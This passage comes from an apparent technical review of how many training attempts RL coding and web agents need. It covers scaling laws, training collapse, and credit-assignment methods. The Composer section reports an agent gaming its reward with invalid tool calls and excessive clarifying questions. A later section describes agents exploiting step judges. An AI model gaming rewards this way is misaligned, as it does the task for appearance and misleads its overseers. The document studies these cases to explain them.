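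A gain on one benchmark can come with a loss on another. After plain GRPO, the model solved six more tasks in SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard, which has only 51. But it solved four fewer of the 113 tasks in a 2026 benchmark also called DeepSWE, and nine fewer of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.1. With SPROUT, it improved on all three.

The amount of training needed also depends on how well the system works. FrogNano, another coding agent, started from the same 4-billion-weight model as Arctic-SWE and reached 61.5% on SWE-bench Verified, with new tasks written for it during training. Liu and colleagues reached 62.0% with about a sixth as many attempts, using 3,606 existing tasks. The two teams used different software to run their agents, so the factor of six is only a rough guide. *ProRL Agent* reports gains at three model sizes from 293 SWE-Gym tasks, so the number of distinct tasks can be very small if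 the agent repeats them.

The totals in the table also leave out many attempts. To sort tasks by difficulty, Zhang and colleagues ran eight attempts at each of at least 1,413 candidate tasks, or more than 11,300 attempts. Testing eight versions of the model during each run took another 3,200, and the final evaluation took about 2,900. Comparing four training sets with three runs each took 122,880 training attempts. A company that wants to know which of several methods works best has to pay for a whole experiment like this, not just the winning run.

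### Does more training keep helping?

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how scores grow with computation. They trained models on mathematics problems and fitted this curve to the pass rate R after C GPU-hours:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the amount of compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, a C_mid of 1,000 GPU-hours and a B of 1. It reaches 40% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 52% after 4,000 and about 58% after 16,000. The first fourfold increase in compute adds 12 points, and the second adds fewer than six.

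Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and its predictions closely matched the model's results up to 100,000. That run made 7,400 updates, which would be about 5.7 million answers at the study's default of 768 per update.

Some design choices changed the performance ceiling, while others changed only how quickly training approached it. Calculating the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The order of the training problems and the way GRPO scales its advantages had much less effect on it. Several methods that led in short runs fell behind in long ones, so small experiments can mislead. Khatri and colleagues had to leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours to get stable curves. Each of the SWE-Gym runs ended well before that point, though the hardware and tasks were different.

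For agents, the kind of data matters as well as the amount. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, varied three quantities separately: the number of environments, the number of tasks, and the number of attempts at each task. They measured the loss, defined as −log of the success rate, and found that the part of the loss that more data could remove shrank as a power of each quantity D. For an 8-billion-weight model on software tasks, the three relationships were

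- environments: D^−0.39
- tasks: D^−0.24
- attempts per task: D^−0.10.

By these formulas, halving the removable loss takes about 6 times as many environments, 18 times as many tasks, or 1,000 times as many attempts per task. The last figure is far outside the 32-fold range that He and colleagues tested, so it only illustrates how flat the curve is. The three ranked in the same order in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and type of task. Most of the benefit of new environments came from new "worlds", such as repositories or apps that the agent hadn't seen. Measuring this took far more attempts than training a useful agent does. Each point on the curves for tasks and environments required 1,000 updates and about 2 million attempts.

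Other work from 2026 gives reasons to doubt that one curve fits every case. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* fitted scaling laws accurately in the game Craftax, but the best use of computation didn't follow a single law throughout training. The study argues against expecting scaling laws in arbitrary environments. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested curves like Khatri and colleagues' on other language models. How well the curves predicted later results depended on the mix of training problems and the kind of test. A developer can therefore use early results to plan a longer run on similar problems, but has much less reason to trust them for a new kind of task.

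### The cost of unstable runs

All these budgets hold only if training works. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on simple tasks, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and a walk across a slippery frozen lake. Each update used 128 attempts, 16 from each of eight starting positions. In several of these tasks, rewards rose at first and then collapsed, while the model's reasoning shrank to a few stock phrases. The researchers call this an "Echo Trap". Training was unlikely to recover once the gradients spiked, which happened after about 11,500 attempts (90 updates) on the lake and 14,100 attempts (110 updates) in Sokoban.

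In one run on the lake task, a sharp drop in the spread of rewards among attempts gave early warning of collapse. The drop came at update 40, and the average reward collapsed at update 90. Stopping at update 40 would have saved 6,400 attempts. When the model trained with PPO, using only the half of the starting positions with the most varied rewards prevented the collapse on this task entirely.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe a collapse that is harder to see. Developers often monitor entropy, which here measures how much the model's reasoning varies between attempts at the same task. But reasoning can vary in wording and still ignore the task. If X is the situation facing the agent and Z is its reasoning, the total variety of its reasoning splits into two parts:

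H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X).

The last term measures how much the reasoning varies within one situation, and developers usually track it. Mutual information, I(X; Z), measures how much the reasoning depends on the situation. It can fall to zero while the last term stays high, and the model then produces varied boilerplate. To test for this "template collapse", Wang and colleagues took a piece of reasoning and calculated which of 64 prompts made it most probable. If the reasoning responds to the situation, this is usually the prompt that produced it. Pure boilerplate is matched to the right prompt only about once in 64 tries. Across their experiments, one estimate of mutual information had a rank correlation of 0.39 with final performance, while the correlations for entropy were slightly negative.

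Their explanation also implies that too many groups in which every attempt fails can damage the model as well as waste computation. The rewards in such groups don't change the model, but a KL penalty or entropy bonus still changes it with its usual strength, whatever the task. Dropping the groups with the least varied rewards improved results on planning, mathematics, web navigation and code.

The surrounding software can also make a run fail. The Arctic-SWE researchers trained repeatedly on 160 tasks that their model could sometimes solve, since a sound method should eventually master them. Two public recipes reached about 70% and then became unstable. One of them, which gave full reward to attempts with malformed tool calls if the agent recovered after a hint, collapsed by the 11th pass through the tasks, or about 8,800 attempts. When Liu and colleagues gave such attempts no reward, the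 collapse came at the 42nd pass, after about 33,600 attempts, so a test of 10,000 attempts would have missed the remaining fault. With further repairs, the model solved 95.8% of the tasks after 200 passes.

Liu and colleagues also show why a milder version of this problem limits what training can achieve. If a model masters solvable tasks at rate g and loses them again at rate d, the share it has mastered settles at

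g / (g + d).

A model that learns nine times as fast as it forgets stays at 90%, however long it trains. The smaller model also forgot tasks in the run on 7,500 tasks, where the system retired each task once the model had solved it in all eight attempts. Its average score on retired tasks fell from 0.95 at update 350 to 0.85 at update 500. Its held-out score had started to decline after update 250 and lost 8.6 points in 200 updates, so about 25,600 attempts made the model worse. The training reward barely showed the decline, because the system counted retired tasks as solved. The larger model forgot almost nothing under the same rule.

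If half of all training runs fail, each success takes two runs on average. For coding agents this is mainly a nuisance, because a developer can save the weights regularly, return to the last good version and try again with other settings. This helps much less if the lost attempts took a year to collect.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Whether these budgets buy new abilities is a matter of dispute. One view is that outcome training teaches a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. The other is that it makes the model more likely to do what it could already do occasionally. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p,

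pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

averaged over all the problems in a test.

An invented example shows why the two views lead to different predictions. Suppose an untrained model solves each problem in a test on 2% of attempts. After training, it solves half of the problems on 60% of attempts and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 rises from 2% to 30%, but its pass@100 falls from 87% to 50% because it can no longer solve half of the problems.

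In 2025, one group reported this pattern, in which the trained model had a higher pass@1 than the original model but a lower pass@k at large k. Another group replied that longer training could raise both. Cheng and colleagues found evidence for each side when they trained two models of 12 and 14 billion weights on mathematics. Usually, and especially on mathematics tests, pass@1 rose and pass@1,024 fell. On a planning puzzle that the larger model rarely solved at first, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%. On a set of programming problems, adding some code to the training data reversed the direction of the change in pass@1,024.

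They also compared the strategies that the 14-billion-weight model used on 240 questions before and after training, with 16 answers to each question each time. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Of the trained model's answers, 12.7% used a strategy that didn't appear in the original model's 16 answers to the same question. This isn't strong evidence that training produced new strategies, because a strategy that the original model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

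Cheng and colleagues also prove, in a simplified setting, that changing how often a model picks its existing strategies can either raise or lower pass@k. A higher pass@1,024 after training therefore doesn't show that the model learned a new strategy. This makes the dispute hard to settle by sampling. If the original model would succeed once in a million attempts, nobody will find that success, and it makes little practical difference whether the later ability counts as new.

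These were single answers without tools. For agents, the SPROUT results allow a rough comparison that Liu and colleagues didn't make themselves.

| Benchmark | Untrained, one attempt | Untrained, best of four | After SPROUT training, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | 62.7% | 88.2% | 84.3% |
| DeepSWE benchmark | 37.2% | 71.7% | 40.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 49.4% | 66.3% | 64.0% |

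On all three, the trained model scored lower with one attempt than the untrained model did with four. The gains are therefore small enough to have come entirely from greater reliability, although the trained model may also have solved some tasks that the untrained model could not. A direct test would be to give both models many attempts at each task and look for tasks that only the trained model solves.

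Reliability may matter most to users, because some tasks allow only one attempt. An agent can try a bug fix four times and keep the version that passes, but it can't do the same with an email to a customer. But if training mainly makes a model more reliable at tasks it can already sometimes do, a wholly unfamiliar kind of work would need more attempts or some other source of knowledge.

### When an attempt takes a month

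Suppose another kind of task also needs 10,240 attempts. One machine would need 71 days to run them all if each took ten minutes, but 853 years if each took a month.

Running attempts side by side helps a great deal, but only up to a point. Each update needs the results of the previous one, so even with 128 copies of the environment, 80 updates take at least 80 times as long as one attempt. (The table ignores the time for the updates themselves.)

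| Length of one attempt | 10,240 attempts, one at a time | 80 updates with 128 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 71 days | 13 hours |
| 1 day | 28 years | 80 days |
| 1 month | 853 years | 6.7 years |

Running all 10,240 month-long attempts at once would take only a month, but they would all come from the untrained model, which would never practise what it had learned. Asynchronous training reduces the waiting, but the model still needs fresh attempts as it learns, because very old ones make training unstable.

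More efficient methods have so far saved too little time to make month-long tasks practical. SPROUT cut the time per update by 39.5%, and the same saving would reduce 853 years to 516. Even the sixfold difference between FrogNano and Arctic-SWE is small compared with the roughly 4,400-fold difference between ten minutes and a month. Methods that learn more from each attempt could make a larger difference, and the next two sections examine them.

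Besides the length of an attempt, another obstacle is that most of the methods described so far need to restart the same task from the same point. GRPO does this eight times per task. SPROUT restarts from the middle of an attempt. To make this possible, it bans background processes, so that everything the agent has changed is on disk at the end of each turn and the system can restore it later. A cell culture, a negotiation or a building site can't be restored this way. PPO with a critic can learn from one attempt per task, so it doesn't need identical restarts, but it still needs thousands of attempts.

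Training also requires failed attempts. On the audited SWE-Gym tasks, 57.8% of training attempts earned the reward, so over 4,300 attempts in each run failed. Those failures did no harm because each happened in a copy of a repository that was then discarded. That many failures would be unacceptable if the agent were moving money, treating patients or changing a live power grid. Developers could start with an agent that rarely fails, but then most attempts would pass and each outcome would provide little information.

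Laboratory work has most of these difficulties. An experiment uses materials and instrument time, more computing power can't speed up some steps, and a contaminated sample can make a good plan fail. Such random errors increase the number of attempts needed to learn. A long project, such as building a business, may also have no agreed test of success. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) reviewed 1,547 papers on agents for long tasks and found that, in both training and evaluation, a single pass-or-fail result becomes less informative as tasks get longer.

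This limits how much agents can practise such work, but they might still handle a month-long project with skills from pre-training and from thousands of shorter tasks. There is some evidence for this kind of transfer. The Arctic-SWE models trained only on Python, but they improved about as much across the whole second version of SWE-bench Pro as they did on its Python tasks. Transfer can also depend on the training method. SPROUT and plain GRPO trained the same model on the same bug fixes, and its score on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench rose by 14.6 points with one method and fell by 10.1 with the other.

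### How far simulated environments help

The obvious way to avoid expensive attempts is to simulate them. Zhang and colleagues generated their 500 artificial websites because real sites are expensive to build for training and hard to reset. The first versions averaged 12.4 defects per site, such as dead links or prices that differed between pages, and an agent could complete only 48.6% of the tasks. Automatic checks and repairs raised this to 94.8%. The small policies trained on the repaired sites also did better on three existing web benchmarks.

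Simulation worked here because a website is already software with explicit rules. Similarly, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that developers can reproduce a coding agent's working environment far more accurately than a robot's. They say the person giving the instructions is the hardest part to reproduce. A laboratory is even harder to simulate. A simulated one can teach an agent to plan experiments and operate instruments, but it can't reliably score a discovery that depends on chemistry its builders don't know.

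Too much artificial data may also do harm. He and colleagues estimate that developers can use about 9.4 artificial environments for each real one, 3.4 artificial tasks for each real task, and only 1.4 artificial attempts for each real attempt before performance starts to collapse. These ratios come from particular generators and models, so others may do better or worse, but they suggest that simulation can expand a supply of real environments several times over without replacing it.

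### Learning from people who use the agent

Deployed agents already make a great many attempts at real tasks. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues at Cursor described how the company uses these attempts to train its coding agent, Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version and turns users' responses into rewards. It then updates the model's weights, checks the new version on several benchmarks and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the training data close to what the current model would produce. Even so, they say the reward is noisy and they need large batches to see progress.

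In a test that compared versions of Composer 1.5 among real users, the method made the agent's edits stay in the user's code 2.28% more often, reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%, and made responses 10.3% faster. This is good evidence that an agent can learn something from deployment, but the improvements in user behaviour are small, and the faster responses may account for some of them. Both behaviours are also indirect measures of quality, because a user may keep a faulty edit without noticing the fault.

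Composer also learned to exploit the reward by making invalid tool calls when it was likely to fail. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call, so these calls let the agent avoid a negative reward. If success earned +1 and failure −1, for example, an agent with a 30% chance of success would average −0.4 by attempting the task and 0 by making an invalid call. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

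In the other case, part of the reward depended on the agent's edits, so the agent couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. It started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some questions are useful, but the reward never gave the agent a reason to stop asking, so the rate of editing would have kept falling. Cursor noticed the decline through its own monitoring and changed the reward, though Jackson and colleagues' argument that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark may still hold over time.

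Cursor's method depends on quick feedback, which users usually give within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work alone for hours, which would make feedback less frequent but clearer, because the user would judge a finished piece of work. They were still adapting their system to this change. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* also lists training on tasks that take people hours as future work.

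In principle, deployment could also supply month-long attempts. If 10,240 customers each gave an agent a month's work, the company would collect all the attempts it needs in one month, and the customers would pay for them. But the attempts would all come from the same version of the model, so 80 rounds of improvement would still take 80 months. Each customer would also have a different task, so the company couldn't compare eight attempts at the same one. And if the agent failed about as often as in the SWE-Gym runs, more than 4,000 customers would lose a month's work in the first round.

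## Do rewards for intermediate steps reduce the number of attempts?

Each of the 10,240 attempts in a SWE-Gym run received a single reward of 1 or 0 at the end. A step reward, also called a process reward, instead scores an intermediate action, such as the search that finds the faulty function. If an agent could learn from each action separately, it might need far fewer attempts. Theory supports this for some tasks but not all. In experiments, step rewards often produce better agents after the same number of attempts, but researchers rarely measure how many attempts step rewards save.

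### When a total is enough

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) consider tasks in which the outcome is the sum of hidden step rewards. The learner has a fixed collection of past attempts and knows only the total for each. It can still estimate the step rewards by looking for values that add up to the right totals, much as one could work out a shop's prices from a pile of receipts that list the items but only the total cost. The resulting estimate of how good a policy is will be off by at most about

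H^(3/2) × √(C × log|R| / n),

where H is the number of steps, n the number of attempts, |R| the number of reward functions the learner considers, and C a measure of coverage. For a given accuracy, the number of attempts therefore grows as a power of H, not exponentially.

Coverage is how well the collected attempts include what a good agent would do. It is measured by C, the largest factor by which a good agent takes some action in some situation more often than the agent that collected the data. Suppose a task has 80 steps with two options each, the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices, and the data come from an agent that chooses by coin flip. A perfect agent picks the right option at each step twice as often as the coin-flipping agent, so C is 2. But it produces the perfect sequence of 80 choices 2⁸⁰ (about 10²⁴) times as often. Jia and colleagues prove that the difficulty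 of learning from outcomes depends on C, although researchers had expected it to depend on the much larger ratio for whole sequences.

Learning from outcome rewards can take more attempts than learning from step rewards. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) calculate that getting within ε of the best policy on an H-step task takes on the order of H⁴/ε² attempts in the worst case when only the total reward for each attempt is known. The known minimum with a reward at every step is on the order of H³/ε². For an 80-step task, step rewards could therefore reduce the number of attempts by a factor of up to about 80, ignoring constants.

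### When every step has to be right

Hidden software tests give no points for individual good steps, so if a fix needs several correct steps, one mistake can reduce the result to 0. Ren and Xie model this by multiplying the step rewards, each 0 or 1, instead of adding them. They prove that the learner may need on the order of 2^H attempts, even when C is only 2. By their formula, getting within 1/8 of the best policy on a 20-step task can take over 260,000 attempts.

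The problem is like a combination lock with one switch per step. The lock stays shut whether one switch is wrong or ten are, so almost every attempt gives the same result. If a light beside each switch showed whether it was set correctly, one attempt would be enough to learn the whole combination.

Agents usually collect new attempts as they learn rather than using a fixed collection. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove that learning from outcome rewards can be efficient in this setting too. It takes about H³/ε² attempts, multiplied by a measure of how varied the situations and actions are. But they also construct a two-step task in which the reward depends on d features. Learning this task takes about d²/ε² attempts with step rewards, but exponentially many in d with only outcome rewards. The two results are compatible because the constructed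 task must have an enormous variety of possible actions.

### Which assumptions fit a pretrained agent?

The exponential result for fixed data assumes that the attempts come from an agent that does no better than chance at each step. A pretrained agent usually does much better. If it gets each of 80 necessary steps right with a probability of 99%, it passes 45% of the time. At 95% per step, it passes 1.7% of the time, and at 90% only 0.02%. The agent at 99% can learn from outcomes without step rewards, but for the agent at 90%, the task is close to the combination lock.

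The reassuring result also depends on a doubtful assumption, that different attempts pass through the same situation. For a language model, the situation is everything in its context, so two attempts that differ in one early word may never share a situation again. Covering the last action then means covering the whole attempt, and the huge number from the coin-flip example applies again. A learner can avoid this if it recognises that two different histories have left a repository or web page in the same condition.

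These theorems concern worst cases and assume that the true reward function is one of the learner's candidates, so they can't predict how many attempts step rewards would save a particular coding agent. They do suggest that step rewards should matter most on long tasks the agent rarely completes.

### Rewarding progress without rewarding circles

A poorly chosen step reward can change which behaviour scores best, as in the boat race where the agent circled through the same targets. Reward shaping avoids this by adding a bonus of a particular form to each action. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell gave the formula as

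F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s is the situation before the action and s′ is the situation after it. The designer chooses Φ to score how promising a situation is, and γ is the discount factor, which is 1 if later rewards count in full.

Suppose a bug fix needs two edits and the agent may take 80 actions. A naive design adds 0.2 to the reward each time the agent makes the first edit. A better design uses the formula with γ = 1 and sets Φ to 0.2 while the first edit is in place and to 0 otherwise, including after the attempt ends.

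| Attempt | Tests alone | With naive bonus | With shaped bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes both edits and finishes | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Makes the first edit and stops | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Makes and undoes the first edit 40 times | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Under the naive bonus, the best strategy by far is to make and undo the edit repeatedly. The shaped bonus gives 0.2 for making the edit and subtracts 0.2 for undoing it. Over a whole attempt, the shaped bonuses add up to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. Every attempt at a task has the same start, and Φ is 0 at the end, so every attempt gets the same total bonus and the best policy doesn't change. Ng and colleagues proved that the best policy stays the same for any Φ, and that no other kind of bonus guarantees this in every environment.

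Shaping has no effect on plain GRPO, which compares only total rewards, because it leaves those totals unchanged. It helps methods that score an action by the rewards that follow it. From any state onwards, the bonuses add up to −Φ of that state, so shaping acts like a baseline that varies with the state.

A baseline that tracks the agent's chance of success during an attempt can save many attempts. GRPO uses a single baseline for the whole attempt, although that chance changes along the way. In *From Outcomes to Actions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) show that the extra noise grows with the square of the gap between the baseline used and the current chance of success. Suppose a task has a pass rate of 30%, and a successful search has just raised the agent's chance to 90%. With a baseline of 0.9, the average squared signal after the search is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With a baseline of 0.3, it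 is 0.09 + 0.6² = 0.45, so training needs about five times as many attempts to judge the later actions equally well. In Jiang and colleagues' search experiment, the gap tended to grow as they allowed more turns.

The chance of success is therefore a natural choice for Φ. On average, an action's advantage equals its own reward plus a shaping bonus with this Φ. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any policy can serve as step rewards without changing the best policy. But rewarding the agent at each step with the predicted chance of success itself can change the best policy. For example, an agent that stayed for ten steps in a position with a 90% chance of success would collect 9 points without making any progress.

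*TRCA* uses the same idea with written criteria. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that 96.5% of a small model's early attempts failed and that 85.6% of groups contained no success, so GRPO could learn nothing from most groups. Yet human and model judges found a useful signal in 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts. Before training, a language model writes lists of useful facts to find, conditions to meet and invalid actions to avoid. One part of the reward scores every step against these lists, so the agent can earn credit for the same thing repeatedly. The other part is Φ(t) − Φ(t−1), where Φ counts the conditions met so far, so each condition earns credit only once. Because Φ doesn't return to 0 at the end, the agent keeps some credit for unfinished work that the original formula would cancel.

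### Comparing attempts at the same point

The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) reviews 56 methods of credit assignment for language models. One of the best known is GiGPO, which Feng, Xue and colleagues introduced in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025). It uses the same attempts as GRPO but also compares them at individual steps.

GiGPO looks for situations that occur in several attempts at the same task, such as the same page of search results in a web shop. It then groups the actions that the agent took there. *STAPO* (2026) explains that each action gets the reward that followed it, worked back from the final outcome. GiGPO compares these rewards within the group and adds the result to the usual advantage, which *State2State* (2026) writes as

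A = A^E + ω A^S,

where A^E compares whole attempts, A^S compares actions from the same situation, and ω sets the weight of the second comparison.

Suppose six attempts reach the same results page. Three open product A, and two of them later pass. The other three open product B and fail. If we divide by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, the step advantage is +1.41 for each attempt that passes and −0.71 for each that fails. On average, opening A gets +0.71 and opening B gets −0.71, so the model learns to prefer A. But the attempt that opened A and later failed still gets −0.71 for opening A, even though that was a good choice.

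In *AdaStep*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this problem by estimating how much of the variation in results comes from the action itself. They shrink the step advantage when later actions or chance events explain most of that variation. Another problem is that attempts on the same page may have made different progress. For example, two attempts may both reach the checkout, but one has the wrong product in the basket. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) points out that comparing their next actions is misleading.

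The method also depends on situations recurring. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, over 65% of the situations appeared in more than one attempt. A model with 7 billion weights succeeded on 90.8% of ALFWorld tasks after training with GiGPO, compared with 77.6% after GRPO.

### Predicting success during an attempt

A critic can score a situation even if it occurs only once. Liu and colleagues found in their tests that ordinary PPO critics were unreliable far from the end of a task, so they developed a critic called SCALE. It predicts both the expected reward and the probability p that the agent will complete the task, and it learns from the final result of every attempt. An action's credit is the change in p plus later changes in p, with decreasing weight, so it resembles shaping with p as Φ.

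SCALE reduces the step credit when the critic's predictions are unreliable. If half the attempts in a batch succeed, always predicting a 50% chance of success gives an average squared error of 0.25. A critic with an error of 0.15 gets a score of 1 − 0.15/0.25 = 0.4. SCALE multiplies this score by the share of the variation in results that the predictions explain. If that share is 0.5, the step credit gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of its full weight.

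Liu and colleagues tested SCALE on five benchmarks. On AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks across simulated apps, an 8-billion-weight model averaged 49.1% after training with SCALE, 40.1% with GiGPO and 26.7% with PPO. The credit for individual steps explains only part of the gain over PPO. The model still scored 44.0% when the researchers kept the success predictions but didn't use them as credit. It scored 39.9% when they removed the predictions altogether, which should have left something close to PPO. Other differences between the two programs therefore probably account for more than half the gain over PPO.

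Credit also had to account for later steps. Rewarding an action only for the immediate change in p lowered the score to 31.1%, well below the version without such credit. An action may seem unhelpful at first but prove useful several steps later, and a prediction can change because the critic is wrong.

Developers can use a separate step-reward model, trained on human labels or on restarted attempts, instead of a critic that learns during training. Restarting an attempt several times from each step measures how the chance of success changes, but eight restarts at each of 80 steps require 640 continuations. These continuations have to be counted too if the goal is to reduce the number of attempts.

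### Judging actions in hindsight

A language model may identify useful actions more easily when given the outcome of the attempt. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents HCAPO, which shows the agent's own model the successful final situation and measures the probability it then assigns to each earlier action. This calculation requires no new attempts and took 8.3% of the training time.

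HCAPO averages the log-probabilities of each action's tokens, converts the average back to a probability, and divides that by the mean probability for all actions in the attempt. If three actions have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, their ratios are 1.5, 1 and 0.5. HCAPO multiplies each ratio by the final reward, discounted for the steps that remained, then standardises the result and adds it to the GRPO advantage. In successful attempts, it ignores negative hindsight scores so the added term can't penalise a step.

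The theory behind the method divides the action's probability with knowledge of the outcome by its probability without it. HCAPO instead divides by the attempt's average. An obvious action with a probability of 0.9 both before and after the model learns the outcome should get a ratio of 1, but in the example it gets 1.5. HCAPO may therefore reward predictable actions as well as important ones. It also provides little information about failed attempts, where the final reward is zero whatever the ratio.

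With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO scored 91.4% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. These scores are well above GRPO's (77.6% and 66.1%), but their lead over GiGPO's (90.8% and 72.8%) is within the variation between GiGPO runs. Tan and colleagues took the comparison figures from earlier papers.

*Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether hindsight scores identify the actions that matter. Zhang ran 27,520 replays from 172 points in ALFWorld attempts, each time repeating the original action or trying one of four alternatives, then letting the agent continue. Scores based on HCAPO had a median rank correlation of only 0.02 with the effects measured in an earlier, smaller set of replays. A 72-billion-parameter model acting as judge did slightly better, at 0.11.

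Zhang then used the scores to choose where to change an action in 30 failed attempts. Trying a better alternative there raised the success rate by 8.5 points over repeating the original action. But choosing the place by score beat choosing it at random by 3.3 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3. This is weak support for the claim that HCAPO works by finding the decisive steps, though not strong evidence against it. The measurements were also noisy, and even after 16 continuations per action, only three of the 172 effects were clearly different from zero.

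### Rescaling credit within a group

Self-Credit, the method of Yin and colleagues, asks the agent which of its own steps mattered and checks the answers against other attempts. Whenever the agent summarises its history, it cites the earlier turns that provided important evidence. Training then matches similar turns across the group, for instance searches that found mostly the same documents, and multiplies the attempt's advantage by a weight for each cited turn:

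- Turns cited in at least two successful attempts and no failed ones get the largest boost in successful attempts.
- Turns cited in both successful and failed attempts get no boost.
- Turns cited in at least two failed attempts and no successful ones can get a larger penalty in failed attempts.

Other cited turns in successful attempts get a standard boost, and uncited turns keep the attempt's original advantage. With hypothetical weights of 2 for repeated success and 1.5 for repeated failure, an advantage of +1.73 would become +3.46, and −0.58 would become −0.87.

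Yin and colleagues trained search agents on 747 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which requires long searches through a fixed set of documents. On the 83 test questions, a 32-billion-weight model scored 47.0% after training with Self-Credit and 33.3% after GRPO. Part of this gain comes from the summaries, which let the agent keep searching. A method with summaries but no special credit scored 36.9%. Self-Credit with randomly chosen citations scored 38.6%, so the choice of turns seems to have mattered, although the 8.4-point gap is only seven questions.

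### Does it matter which steps get the credit?

Other evidence on this point conflicts. In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on customer-service tasks in which the verifier checks the final state of a database. All versions learned from the same attempts and differed only in the distribution of credit. Spreading the credit over all turns raised the average held-out score from 0.522 to 0.563. Concentrating it on the turns that visibly changed the database gave 0.510, and moving it to random turns gave 0.513.

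Concentrating credit did harm because a successful attempt needed five to eight tool calls, but the database usually changed only at the last one. The agent had to look up an order before exchanging it, for example, but the look-up earned no credit. In an artificial task, concentrated credit beat uniform credit only when the verifier could check more than about 80% of the necessary steps.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that it matters which steps get which mix of whole-attempt and step credit. Its method varies the proportions of the two from step to step. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded on 96.9% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 88.5% when the proportions were shuffled among the steps, 85.9% with only whole-attempt credit, and 84.6% with only step credit.

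These results are consistent if step credit works best when added to credit for the whole attempt. Zhou and colleagues' concentrated version took credit away from necessary steps, while the ALFWorld method usually kept some credit for the whole attempt. GiGPO, HCAPO, SCALE and Self-Credit also keep a signal from the whole attempt. Zhou and colleagues' comparison also covers only a single update, and the effects of credit placement might differ over hundreds of updates.

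### Step judges as new targets

If a model's judgment of a step affects the reward, the agent can learn to influence that judgment. For example, a Self-Credit agent could cite every turn to earn more credit. When Yin and colleagues removed the extra penalty for turns that recurred in failed attempts, the 8-billion-weight model searched excessively and didn't learn to settle on an answer, probably because it was seeking credit for cited turns. Its score fell from 40.6% to 26.5%, slightly below GRPO's.

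A critic that keeps learning is harder to exploit than a fixed judge, because real outcomes correct it. A fixed judge that rewards confident messages would keep rewarding them even when they turn out to be false. If such a message raises the critic's predicted chance of success from 30% to 90%, the prediction must fall to zero when the tests fail. But the message still gets credit if that later drop is given little weight, and the critic needs time to learn from the mistake.

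Even without any deception, learning the step rewards first and then treating them as fixed is risky. Chen and colleagues show that an agent can get stuck in situations where its attempts never reveal the error in the learned rewards, so in the worst case no number of attempts is enough. Their method avoids this by estimating rewards and values together as new attempts arrive.

### What the comparisons show about efficiency

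The reported scores for most of these methods were measured after a fixed amount of training. All figures in the table are success or accuracy rates in per cent.

| Method | Model size (billion weights) | Benchmark | GRPO | GiGPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | 7 | ALFWorld | 77.6 | 90.8 | 91.4 |
| HCAPO | 7 | WebShop | 66.1 | 72.8 | 73.8 |
| SCALE | 7 | ALFWorld | 77.6 | 90.8 | 97.4 |
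| SCALE | 7 | WebShop | 66.1 | 72.8 | 83.8 |
| SCALE | 8 | AppWorld | 31.7 | 40.1 | 49.1 |
| SCALE | 8 | BFCL-v4 (tool calls) | 37.8 | 47.3 | 51.8 |
| Self-Credit | 8 | BrowseComp-Plus | 27.7 | 26.1 | 40.6 |
| Self-Credit | 32 | BrowseComp-Plus | 33.3 | 38.2 | 47.0 |
| Self-Credit | Gemma4-E4B | GAIA (web research) | 34.3 | 13.3 | 39.2 |

Liu and colleagues gave every method the same number of attempts, and each round of SCALE took about as long as a round of GRPO or GiGPO. This comparison is the clearest evidence that better credit assignment lets an agent learn more from each attempt. The evidence is weaker on ALFWorld and WebShop, where Liu and colleagues probably reused published results for the 7-billion-parameter baselines, since those results match Tan and colleagues' figures to the decimal.

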